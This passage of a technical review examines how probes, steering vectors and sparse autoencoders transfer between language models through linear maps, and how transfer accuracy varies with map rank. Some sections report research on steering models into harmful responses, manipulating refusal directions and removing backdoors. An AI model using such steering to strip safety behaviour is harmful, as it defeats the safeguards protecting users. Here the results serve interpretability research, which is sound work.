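Fitting on fresh texts from the same task avoids this identity, but the test is still easy. Sentiment is one of the main ways reviews differ, so a map fitted on reviews learns how to map it. A map fitted on Wikipedia maps sentiment correctly only if the relation it learned from other differences between texts also holds for sentiment. Success with general text is therefore better evidence of shared structure, but failure is harder to interpret, because general text may vary too little in sentiment for the fit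 to learn anything about it.

### Transfer between three model families

Sadeghi and Becker used the stronger test. They fitted ridge maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. They then transferred probes and mean differences for truthfulness and sentiment in both directions between each pair of models. The table shows the share of native performance that each kept under the correct rule and under the wrong one:

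| Concept | Transfer | Probe, correct rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama to Qwen | 81% | 62% | 64% | 61% |
| Truthfulness | Llama to Gemma | 89% | 10% | 44% | 30% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen to Llama | 83% | 74% | 54% | 39% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 10% | 53% | 21% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma to Llama | 91% | 83% | 62% | −13% |
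| Truthfulness | Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 87% | 69% | −3% |
| Sentiment | Llama to Qwen | 89% | 84% | 93% | 85% |
| Sentiment | Llama to Gemma | 86% | −10% | 72% | 32% |
| Sentiment | Qwen to Llama | 91% | 86% | 65% | 45% |
| Sentiment | Qwen to Gemma | 91% | 17% | 70% | 28% |
| Sentiment | Gemma to Llama | 91% | 86% | 70% | 5% |
| Sentiment | Gemma to Qwen | 91% | 85% | 81% | 7% |

The correct rule did better than the other in every comparison, and by a wide margin for probes transferred into Gemma and steering vectors transferred out of it. A Procrustes rotation, for which the two rules are the same, transferred probes about as well as ridge regression in 10 of the 12 cases, but did worse for sentiment probes transferred into Gemma.

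Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and steering kept less than the probe did in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. Only one case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, showed strong sharing for probes and weak sharing for steering. Two cases showed strong sharing for both, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the thresholds. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the gap between probes and steering as a tendency. The 12 cases involve only three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects many of the cases.

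Part of the gap between probes and steering comes from how the probes are measured. When Sadeghi and Becker compared probes by the separation between classes instead of AUROC, the probes kept only 65–79% of that separation, and steering kept less than the probes in 9 of the 12 cases. The gap was clearer for a third concept, whether the model fails to answer a factual question correctly. Probes for this concept kept 82–92% of the separation, while steering the model to say it didn't know kept 30–79% of the native effect.

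Errors in the maps may cause some of the steering loss. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance on held-out neutral text but only 13–47% on the concept texts. For a probe, the map has to predict only one direction of A correctly. A steering vector may be more sensitive to errors, because any stray component the map adds can disturb B's predictions on neutral text. This would use up some of the allowed side effect without changing how strongly B expresses the concept.

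A transferred steering vector can steer B without resembling B's own vector. For sentiment, the vectors mapped into Gemma were almost perpendicular to Gemma's mean difference (cosines of −0.17 and −0.02) but had about 70% of its effect. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process both images and text. Text-derived emotion vectors steered selectively after maps fitted on images transferred them to other models, despite cosines of only 0.18–0.29. Maps fitted on 3,000 generic photographs also transferred image-derived emotion vectors, so the fit did not need pictures of emotional faces.

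### Transferring a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder contains thousands of probes and steering vectors. For each feature, the encoder has a direction that acts as a probe for whether the feature is present, and the decoder has a direction that it adds to its output, like a steering vector, when the feature is active.

Chen and colleagues transfer all these weights at once. Starting from an activation of B, they map it to A, apply A's autoencoder and map the reconstruction back to B. Because both maps are affine, the three steps are equivalent to a single autoencoder for B. If E is A's encoder matrix, with one column per feature, and D is its decoder matrix, with one row per feature, the new matrices are

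W_BAE and DW_AB

The encoder follows the probe rule and the decoder follows the steering rule. The offsets of the maps change only the autoencoder's own offsets.

In three pairs of models from the same family, the transferred autoencoders left 39–52% of the variance unexplained before further training, compared with 11–21% for the originals in the smaller models. They were still a useful starting point for further training, and Chen and colleagues saved compute in Pythia by using them this way. Fitting the map took only about 1% of the compute needed to fully train the larger model's autoencoder. However, the saving leaves out the compute used to train the smaller model's autoencoder, about two-thirds of such a run, so it is real only if that autoencoder already exists or is wanted anyway. For small autoencoders, fitting the map could take more compute than it saves.

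To find out which features transfer badly, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version, and semantic otherwise. For each feature, they correlated its estimated contributions to next-token prediction in the larger and smaller models. In GPT-2, structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger model may use its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. The classification is noisy, though, because it depends on how well the rewrites preserve structure.

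Individual probes and steering vectors also transferred unevenly. Probes transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M worked well on most of the eight datasets, but those built on autoencoder features did poorly at identifying programming and natural languages. Retraining these probes on the same transferred features restored their accuracy, so the features still contained the information needed to identify the languages.

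In Gemma-2, Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make the model respond in a given language. The table shows the share of responses in that language:

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
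| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

Steering vectors for a language transferred better when that language was more common in the web text used to fit the map. The Greek vector, for example, lost almost all of its effect when mapped from 2B to 9B, even though both models had effective Greek vectors of their own. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred weakly. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because they computed those vectors on chat prompts, whose special tokens never appear in the web text. Both results suggest that the map was fit on too little of the relevant text to transfer these vectors well, even between two models of the same family.

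### How much the map's training text matters

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, mapped steering vectors between Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For most of eleven concepts, the mapped vectors steered a model nearly as well as its own. But the researchers fitted each map by least squares on the same texts that defined the steering vector, which can make transfer succeed automatically. This seems to have happened in some of their results. On questions about a survival instinct, Llama-2 gave the matching answer a probability of 33.9% without steering, 60.0% with its own vector, and 59.95% and 59.97% with the vectors mapped from the other two models.

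Huang and colleagues also fitted maps on text about a different concept, which is a better test. For harmfulness, steering with matched maps made 94% of responses harmful on average over the six ordered pairs of models, compared with 0–4% without steering. With maps fitted on another concept's text, the average fell to 51%, with a range of 32% to 94%. For the other concepts, most of the mapped vectors still moved the model in the right direction. They conclude that one map can serve many concepts, but the harmfulness results only partly support this.

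Huang and colleagues also found that a vector from a weak model can steer a stronger one. Steering Qwen2-0.5B with its own vector made at most 54% of its responses harmful, but mapping the same vector into Qwen2-7B made over 85% of the larger model's responses harmful. Since they fitted this map on text for the same concept, much of the vector's effect may have come from the larger model's activations.

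Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, varied the map's training text while keeping everything else the same. They used 11 models from five families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and tested up to 110 ordered pairs with three tools:

- a refusal direction, which makes a model refuse harmless requests
- a correctness direction, which picks the right answer to multiple-choice questions from ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions)
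- a sentiment probe

Each tool was a mean difference, transferred by the steering rule. For refusal, the table shows the share of the native tool's gain over no steering that the transferred tool achieved. For correctness, it shows the same share, but with gain measured over choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Refusal directions were compared at a fixed strength for each receiving model, not at a fixed level of side effects.

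| Map's training text | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Accuracy of sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and similar tasks | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| General questions and the task's own text | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Native tool | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

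Unlike Huang and colleagues, they fitted the map on different texts from those used to define the probes and steering vectors, so the setup did not guarantee the near-native results. Random directions had at most 1% of the native effect on refusal. When they fitted the map on general questions alone, refusal steering transferred about as well within model families (58%) as between them (53%), but the averages for individual receiving models ranged from 12% to 81%.

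The ARC result shows that training the map on text about the right subject may not be enough. The general questions already included 600 from ARC, but without answers. The correctness direction is applied to activations at the end of a question followed by a candidate answer, and it transferred much better once the map's training text included such answers.

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by how well the training text covers the tool's direction. Their coverage score, c, shrinks the steering vector's component along each principal direction of A's activations by the same factor as ridge regression does, and divides the vector's new length by the old one. A score of 1 means that the training activations vary strongly in all the directions the vector uses, and 0 means that they don't vary in any of them. If the two networks are linearly related on the texts involved, the angle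 θ between the expected transferred vector and the expected native one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of networks and the tool. Refusal vectors with a score of at least 0.95 kept 99% of the native effect on average, while those below 0.8 kept 4%. For a given map, though, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would do best.

Coverage may also explain why *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, 2026) found that maps fitted on one reasoning domain failed on another, with an average R² (share of variance explained) of −3.83. A negative R² means that the map predicts less accurately than always guessing the average activation. Armstrong and colleagues found the same kind of failure, with an R² of 0.48 within a domain and −1.94 on other domains. A single linear map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47, so one map was enough for all of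 them, and the failures came from applying a map outside its training data.

Transfer is less useful in practice because it needs task text. For refusal, transfer reached 102% with 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. But a refusal direction built in the receiving model from the same number of prompts reached 97%, so transfer saved no labelling. For ARC, the transferred direction was as useful as about 25 labelled questions, because the correct answers could not be identified from the receiving model's unlabelled activations.

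Other studies of steering between families are less conclusive. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger), but Armstrong and colleagues note that the maps were trained on each task's own data. They also cite Syed (2026), who mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four families. The mapped direction changed the models' behaviour about as much as random directions did.

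*Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (Agarwal, 2026) tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that the transferred vectors had a win rate of 71.0% at the best strength for each pair, compared with 68.0% for native vectors, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). A baseline scored 65.7%, so even native steering added little by this measure, and matching it is weak evidence of transfer.

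Agarwal also found that transfer worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. The models in *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* have 1 to 3 billion parameters, so they fall on both sides of this threshold. Armstrong and colleagues found no such limit when the map's training data included task text. Refusal steering reached 97% and 102% of the native effect in their two smallest receiving models, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

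## How accuracy changes with rank in published experiments

Most studies of transfer between networks fit only a full-rank map, so they cannot show how many directions the transfer needs. Few researchers have published a rank curve, which plots transfer accuracy against the rank of the map. The most detailed curves for language models come from a 2026 LessWrong forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, by a solo researcher about four weeks into the field. When both models were Llamas, accuracy rose abruptly with rank on one task and steadily on another, but it hardly changed with rank between Gemma and Qwen.

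### The models and their similarity

The researcher ran 10,000 prompts from a general collection of text through six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and recorded activations at nine evenly spaced depths. Two models therefore have 81 pairs of layers to compare. The table gives the highest and the mean debiased CKA over these layer pairs:

| Models | Highest CKA | Mean CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |
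| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |

The similarity between families was weak but not due to chance, since none of 500 random shufflings of the prompts produced a CKA as high as the real one. It peaked in late layers and dropped sharply in the last few. The two Llama models were most similar in their first layers, probably because both use the same tokenizer. Their final layers also had a CKA of 0.886. Meta made both models by pruning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so they are more closely related than two networks that started from different random weights.

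A useful map can exist even when CKA is low. Kotama and colleagues stitched Pythia to RWKV with some success, although CKA between corresponding layers averaged only 0.05. The researcher therefore tested directly whether probes still worked after the mapping.

### Accuracy at each rank

The tests covered two of the five pairs, Llama-1B with Llama-3B and Gemma-2B with Qwen-1.5B. The researcher fitted the maps on the 10,000 general prompts, at ranks from 4 to 256 and by ridge regression for full rank. Three probes classified texts by topic (sport or not), sentiment (positive or negative) and toxicity (toxic or harmless). Two others predicted the next token and its part of speech. A dash marks a figure that the post does not include, and "rank not given" marks results from a summary table that omits the rank:

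| Models and task | Rank 4 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 | Full rank | Rank not given | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, topic | about 50% | just above 50% | 97% | – | – | – | 98.6% |
| Llama, sentiment | about 50% | – | – | about 75% | – | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama, toxicity | – | – | – | – | – | 73.9% | – |
| Llama, part of speech | – | – | 49.3% | – | – | – | 48.5% |
| Llama, next token | 19.1% | 35.4% | 47.7% | 51.2% | 58.9% | – | 63.4% |
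| Gemma–Qwen, topic | – | – | – | – | – | 71.3% | – |
| Gemma–Qwen, sentiment | – | – | – | – | – | about 50% | – |
| Gemma–Qwen, toxicity | – | – | – | – | – | 63.6% | – |
| Gemma–Qwen, part of speech | 25–30% | 25–30% | 25–30% | 25–30% | – | – | 37.8% |
| Gemma–Qwen, next token | at most 4.6% | at most 4.6% | at most 4.6% | at most 4.6% | 4.9% | – | 75.3% |

Between the Llama models, the topic probe was hardly better than guessing up to rank 32, but almost matched the native probe at rank 128. A rank-128 map between these two models has a tenth of the free parameters of a full-rank one. The researcher calls the rise a phase transition, but reports no accuracy between ranks 32 and 128, so the rise could have happened within a few ranks or gradually over all 96.

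Sentiment accuracy rose less steeply, staying near 50% up to rank 16 and reaching about 75% at rank 256. The summary table gives 66.7% for what seems to be the same test. The transferred probe keeps 69% of the native probe's above-chance accuracy if the 75% figure is used, and 46% if the 66.7% figure is used. If the summary table reports the full-rank map, sentiment accuracy fell between rank 256 and full rank, but this is not clear from the post. Toxicity accuracy improved slightly with rank and had the flattest curve of the three.

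Next-token accuracy rose with every increase in rank. From rank 4 to rank 128, each doubling of the rank added 5.7 percentage points on average. The next doubling added 3.5 points, and the three doublings from 256 to 2,048, the full width of Llama-1B, added only 7.7 points in total. The rank-128 map reached 81% of the full-rank map's accuracy. Part of the last gain may come from a change of method, because the researcher used ridge regression only for the full-rank map.

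A binary probe uses a single direction, so its accuracy can change abruptly when the map begins to preserve that direction. A next-token probe has separate weights for every token in the vocabulary, and each added direction can help it separate a few more tokens, so we expect its accuracy to change more smoothly with rank. Part-of-speech accuracy also generally rose with rank. At rank 128 it slightly exceeded the native probe's accuracy, which the researcher attributes to noise.

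### Why the Gemma–Qwen curves are hard to interpret

Raising the rank of the map between Gemma and Qwen did not improve accuracy for sentiment or toxicity, and did not steadily improve it for parts of speech or next tokens. The researcher concludes that models of different families share only broad linguistic features at this scale. Judging by several of the figures, problems in the procedure could have contributed to the flat curves.

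The next-token test covered only the 500 most frequent of the 83,499 token strings that Gemma's and Qwen's vocabularies share. Full-rank transfer was right 4.9% of the time. The post includes no score for always guessing the most common token, but a comma or "the" can make up around 5% of English text, so the transferred probe may have done no better than such guessing.

The researcher attributes the low score to disagreement between the models, whose predictions for the same context matched only 10.3% of the time. If that is the ceiling, the map reached about half of it. The map came closer when any of the top five guesses counted, scoring 18.0% against a ceiling of 20.2%. But 10.3% is hard to reconcile with the native scores, which were 66.8% for Gemma and 75.3% for Qwen. If the researcher scored both models on the same tokens, they must both have been right, and therefore agreed, on at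 least 42% of them. The two tokenizers split text differently, so the comparison may have used positions that do not correspond. If the map was also fitted on mismatched positions, increasing the rank could not have corrected the problem.

The topic probe gives another reason for caution. The researcher also fitted maps on each task's own texts, which normally makes transfer easier. Between the Llama models, this raised sentiment accuracy to 81.1% and toxicity accuracy to 77.0%. Between Gemma and Qwen, it lowered topic accuracy from 71.3% to 50.2% and toxicity accuracy from 63.6% to 58.9%. The researcher finds the topic result puzzling. A least-squares map fitted on the texts that define a probe should almost automatically preserve the difference between the classes, even between unrelated networks. An accuracy of 50.2% therefore suggests overfitting or a misplaced threshold more than a lack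 of shared structure. A misplaced threshold can put every text in the same class, which gives 50% accuracy even if the probe ranks the texts well.

The choice of layers may also have favoured the Llama pair. The Llama next-token maps connected the final layers of both models, while the Gemma–Qwen maps connected layers 18 and 23, the pair with the highest CKA. The maps that Gorbett and Jana fitted worked only at the very end of the network. Depth may matter less here because the forum researcher trained a separate probe for each model, but the two pairs still differ in layer depth as well as model family.

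Other studies found much better transfer between model families. Sadeghi and Becker fitted full-rank maps on about as many general texts, and sentiment probes kept 91% of their above-chance performance when transferred between Gemma and Qwen. Their models were newer and several times larger, so size could explain some of the difference.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) is a closer comparison, because its maps must have had low rank. It reports least-squares maps for all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Each map had up to 2,048 × 2,048 entries but was fitted on only 128 examples, which limits its rank to 128. In the test, a mapped activation was matched to the nearest of 32 held-out activations, one of which came from the same example. At the final layer, the maps found the right example 70–97% of the time, compared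 with 3.1% for guessing. The best map connected SmolLM2, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a different architecture. Examples can differ in many ways, so telling 32 apart is probably easier than reading their sentiment. Still, maps of rank 128 or less carried a good deal of information between model families.

### What the ranks in the forum study mean

The post describes the maps in one place as carrying model B's activations into model A's space, where A's probe reads them, and in another as doing the reverse. Both are reasonable tests. The choice would hardly affect the accuracy ceiling for the Llama models, whose native scores are close (84.5% and 86.2% for sentiment, 63.9% and 63.4% for next tokens), but it determines which model's activations the rank limit applies to, and therefore which directions the map keeps.

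The only description of the low-rank fit is that W is a product of two thin matrices. Reduced-rank regression, truncating a ridge map and training the factors by gradient descent all produce such a product, but they can keep different directions at the same rank. In the earlier four-coordinate example, tense became readable at rank 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the procedure. So we can't conclude that Llama-1B and Llama-3B share topic through a direction numbered between 33 and 128, because another fitting method might have carried topic at a much lower rank.

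The researcher acknowledges that one pair of each kind is too few to generalise from. Two pairs are also too few to separate the effect of family from the effects of tokenizer, width, layer and shared ancestry.

### Low-rank stitching of image networks in 2021

Csiszárik and colleagues showed that accuracy at a given rank depends on how the map is fitted. They stitched pairs of Tiny-10 image classifiers through maps of rank 4, 8 and 16. For direct matching, they used reduced-rank regression. For task-loss matching, they wrote the map as a product of two thin matrices and trained it using the loss on the stitched network's output. They repeated each fit five times and measured accuracy relative to the receiving network's.

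Task-loss matching did better at all three ranks. The main text shows plots for two layers, and an appendix shows the rest. Results for ResNet-20 were similar. How restrictive each rank is depends on the layer, because Tiny-10 has 16 channels in its first two layers, 32 in the next three and 64 in the last three. A rank of 16 is no restriction in the first two layers, but it removes three-quarters of the possible directions in the last three.

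Their explanation is that the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the most useful to the receiving network. They conclude that similarity measures that first reduce activations to their largest principal components may miss relevant information.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. Task-loss matching also did better without a rank limit, so some of its advantage at ranks 4, 8 and 16 may be unrelated to which directions the map keeps. A fairer comparison would measure how much accuracy each method loses relative to its own full-rank result.

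Their other experiments suggest one reason why least squares falls short. They matched Tiny-10's activations just before a step that sets every negative value to zero, so least squares also fits differences between negative values that this step then erases. Direct matching improved significantly when they weighted the fit towards large activations. Weighting by the gradient of the network's output, which should identify the activations that matter most, brought no consistent improvement. These fits had no rank limit, but the problem could be worse at low rank, because a map might use some of its few directions for variation that the next step removes.

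Setting entries of the maps to zero, instead of lowering their rank, produced a similar pattern. With 80–90% of the entries at zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped drastically, while task-loss matching still found a useful map. Training on the task seems to work better in general when the map is restricted.

Nine directions can be enough for a ten-class task, so task-loss matching can succeed at low rank even if the networks share little else. A good score at rank 16 may partly reflect what the task-loss training added, and it does not show that the two networks have only 16 directions in common.

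### A bottleneck between two language models

*BridgeKV* (Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear map with a narrower alternative in a practical system. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. It uses this store, the KV cache, to generate each new token. In BridgeKV, a large model processes the prompt, a map converts its cache into the form that a smaller model of the same family uses, and the smaller model generates the answer.

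With BridgeKV, a request took 2.96 seconds when Llama-3.1-8B processed the input and Llama-3.2-1B generated the output, compared with 2.80 seconds for the small model alone and 8.83 for the large one. Across six pairs of models and five datasets, BridgeKV always outperformed the small model fine-tuned on the task, and it closed up to 80% of the gap to the large model.

For this Llama pair, Behnam and colleagues tested five designs for the map on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer by the longest sequence of words the two have in common:

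| Design of the map | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Linear | 64.38 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 64.83 |
| Convolutional (combines neighbouring tokens) | 63.86 |
| Bottleneck | 63.37 |
| Linear plus a nonlinear correction (the final design) | 66.99 |

The bottleneck scored about one point below the linear map, but we can't attribute the difference to rank alone because the two also differ in normalisation and linearity. The bottleneck projects each vector to a smaller width, normalises it, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result to the width the small model needs. Behnam and colleagues do not report the bottleneck's width, so we can't plot its score against rank. The linear map's rank is at most 512, because the large model's keys have 1,024 coordinates per layer and the small model's have 512.

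The design with one hidden layer is a better comparison for the bottleneck, since both are nonlinear. By default, its hidden layer's width is halfway between the input and output widths, which would be 768 for this pair. This design scored 1.46 points higher than the bottleneck, so narrowing may have lowered the bottleneck's score, although normalisation could also explain the difference.

Behnam and colleagues say that the bottleneck started to overfit early, even with more training data. They regard it as more expressive than the linear map because it is nonlinear. The bottleneck's width alone is unlikely to explain the overfitting, because a narrow layer can have fewer parameters than a full linear map, which would normally reduce overfitting.

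In this table, the linear map is only 2.6 points, or 4%, below the final design, although the paper says that linear maps between caches degrade sharply. The paper also reports that some layers of the small model have no strong linear relation to any layer of the large model. A higher rank would not help for these layers, because even a full-rank linear map can't represent the relation. The nonlinear correction may be useful mainly for them.

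### When only part of the map has low rank

Some studies vary a rank without limiting how many directions pass between the networks. *Stitched ViTs are Flexible Vision Backbones* (2023) joins a small and a large vision transformer, trained to label the parts of a photograph. A low-rank update is added to each stitching layer, but the layer itself is not restricted to low rank. Different low ranks gave similar results, and the combinations of the two networks that used the most computation did worse without the update. The researchers suggest that the update prevents overfitting.

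The lenses that Pettyjohn and colleagues trained within GPT-2 are similar, because each is the identity matrix plus a low-rank correction. In both cases, the main part of the map can carry far more directions than the stated rank. A flat curve then means that the correction is simple, but it doesn't measure how many directions the two networks share.

BridgeKV also compares ranks. After fitting the map, Behnam and colleagues sometimes trained low-rank updates to the small model's own weights. For a pair of Llama models with 3 and 1 billion parameters, updates of rank 8 and rank 16 both gave a ROUGE-L of 65.66. The small model needed an update of rank 8 at most, but the separate map that carried the cache to it was not limited to that rank.

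### Comparing ranks across tasks and models

One way to summarise a rank curve is to find the rank at which it levels off. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), researchers used reduced-rank regression to predict people's brain activity from a language model's activations. At each rank, they calculated the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of prediction accuracy across the recorded signals. They defined the saturation rank as the lowest rank at which all five percentiles had reached 99% of their maximum, leaving out any whose maximum was close to zero. This definition guards against choosing a rank at which the average has levelled off but some signals are still improving.

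The same problem arises between networks, since a single saturation rank for the Llama pair would depend on which tasks we included. Next-token accuracy at rank 256 was only 87% of its full-rank value, so its saturation rank must be higher than 256, while the topic probe was already within two points of native accuracy at rank 128. Accuracy also may not level off at its highest value. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which introduced UNLOCK, found that raising the rank did not steadily improve accuracy, even with plenty of examples.

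Comparing models of different widths at the same rank can also mislead. *Linear operators between language model families* includes maps from four sizes of Qwen2.5, with the source activations first reduced to their largest principal components. In one version, every model kept 768 components. In the other, each kept enough components to account for 85% of its variance. The scores are the share of variance explained beyond what the current token alone predicts:

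| Source model | 768 components | Components with 85% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.580 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.572 | 0.539 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.570 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 | 0.572 |

Larger models appeared to be worse sources when the number of components was fixed, but better sources when the share of variance was fixed. The results differ because 768 components contain 98.6% of the variance in the smallest model but only 75.7% in the largest.

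## Why accuracy can jump at a particular rank

A probe's accuracy can jump at a particular rank because reduced-rank regression adds directions in order of variance, and the direction the probe needs may come late in that order. The rank at which accuracy jumps therefore doesn't measure how complex the task is. A misplaced threshold or wide gaps between the tested ranks can produce a similar curve, and the published results don't rule out either explanation.

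### The score at rank k

Let w be a probe trained on B's own activations, written as a column of weights, and leave out constant offsets for now. Reduced-rank regression gives the map WV_kV_kᵀ, where the columns v₁, …, v_k of V_k are the first k predicted components. For a text with activation x in A, the probe's score is

xWV_kV_kᵀw = (xWv₁)(v₁ᵀw) + … + (xWv_k)(v_kᵀw)

Each term in the score is the text's coordinate along one predicted component multiplied by the probe's weight on that component. Raising the rank by one adds one term and leaves the others unchanged. Any part of w outside the first k components doesn't affect the score.

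The order of the terms depends only on how much the full map's predictions vary along each component, over the texts used to fit the map. The task's labels don't affect the order, which is why length came before topic in the earlier two-coordinate example.

### Two curves that end at 97.7%

A simple model shows how much the order matters. Suppose the two classes are equally common. Within each class, the coordinates along the predicted components are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread in both classes. Let g_j be the gap between the class means along component j, in within-class standard deviations. If the probe weights the components in the best way, the squared gaps add up, and the gap between the two classes' scores at rank k is

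G_k = √(g₁² + … + g_k²)

With a threshold midway between the class means, accuracy is Φ(G_k/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A total gap of 4 gives an accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%.

This gap might lie wholly in component 40, or it might be spread evenly over 256 components. In the even case each component has a gap of 4/√256 = 0.25, so G_k is 0.25√k. The two rank curves are:

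| Rank | All in component 40 | Even over 256 components |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 59.9% |
| 16 | 50% | 69.1% |
| 39 | 50% | 78.2% |
| 40 | 97.7% | 78.5% |
| 64 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 256 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Both tasks are binary, and their probes are equally accurate at full rank. The curves differ only because the classes are separated along different components in each task.

We can apply the same model to the topic probe transferred between the two Llama models. Its accuracy was just above 50% at rank 32 and 97% at rank 128. If the gap were spread evenly over the first 128 components, accuracy would be 63% at rank 4 and 83% at rank 32. Under these assumptions, nearly all of the gap must lie in components 33 to 128. If it were spread evenly over those 96 components, accuracy at rank 64 would be 86%. If it lay in a single component, accuracy at rank 64 would be either about 50% or about 97%.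 We can't tell which of these is right without a result for rank 64.

Accuracy can also stay flat or fall as rank increases. If A's predictions contain no class difference, accuracy is 50% at every rank. As an example of a fall, suppose ten components separate the classes equally well in B's own activations, with a gap of 2 each, so the probe weights them equally. If A's predictions contain the class difference only along the first component, accuracy drops from 84% at rank 1 to 62% at rank 10, because the other nine components add noise to the score but no signal.

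### One direction is enough for any binary probe

If we already have the probe, we can build a map of rank 1 that preserves its score exactly. The map sends x to

(xWw)wᵀ/|w|²

Every output is a multiple of wᵀ, so the rank is 1. Applying the probe to the output gives xWw, the same score as with the full-rank map, because wᵀw = |w|². In the earlier three-coordinate example, reduced-rank regression needed rank 3 to carry tense, but a rank-1 map that sends x to (0, 0, x₃) carries it perfectly.

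A rank-1 map built from the probe works for any binary probe, however subtle the property. So when a curve rises at rank 100, it is because reduced-rank regression put about 99 other directions ahead of the last one the probe needed. The rise isn't evidence that the property needs 100 directions. The rank-1 map doesn't help us discover what two networks share, since we have to know the probe to build it. But it shows why a map trained on a task can succeed at a much lower rank than one fitted to reproduce activations, as in the image-network experiments of 2021.

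### Where class differences lie in real activations

Both shapes in the table have some support from measurements within single models. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, used pairs of texts that assert and deny the same thing, such as a review followed by "positive" and the same review followed by "negative". They took the differences between the paired activations in the middle of Llama-2-7B, computed the principal components of these differences, and classified texts using one component at a time. These are some of the accuracies, with activations taken either at the answer or at the full stop after it:

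| Dataset and token | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, answer | 100% | 47% | 53% | 45% | 57% |
| Comparisons, full stop | 56% | 52% | 56% | 94% | 55% |
| Amazon reviews, answer | 94% | 47% | 51% | 50% | 54% |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 53% | 92% | 49% | 54% | 50% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), answer | 77% | 59% | 77% | 60% | 56% |

For the comparisons, almost all the class information was in one component, which was the first component at the token before the full stop and the fourth at the full stop. A rank curve built from the full-stop activations would therefore stay near chance up to rank 3 and jump at rank 4. For SNLI, the information was less concentrated. Taking differences within pairs removes most of the variation unrelated to the answer, so we expect the components that carry class information to come later in ordinary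 text.

The same kind of property can also account for very different shares of the variance in different tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the share of the activations' variance along a probe's direction for truth ranged from 0.5% to 29% across nine tasks. If such a direction were a principal component, a share of 29% would put it among the first three, because at most three components can each hold that much. With a share of 0.5%, it could be as late as about the 200th.

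Those shares come from the tasks' own texts, and the order is usually less favourable when we fit the map on general text. Suppose the means of sport and other texts differ by 4 within-class standard deviations along a component, and the within-class variance is 1. If half the texts are about sport, the class difference adds 4 to the component's variance, making it 5. If only 2% are, it adds 0.31, making it 1.31. Many components unrelated to sport could then have more variance than this one, even though it separates the classes just as well as before.

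The first few dozen components often contain much of the information in a model's activations. In the six language models tested in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), 30 components out of about 5,000 dimensions held 40–90% of the variance. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that keeping only the first 64 components barely changed the AUROC of probes based on mean differences. A map between models could need more components, because they also depend on which parts of one model's activations can be predicted from the other's.

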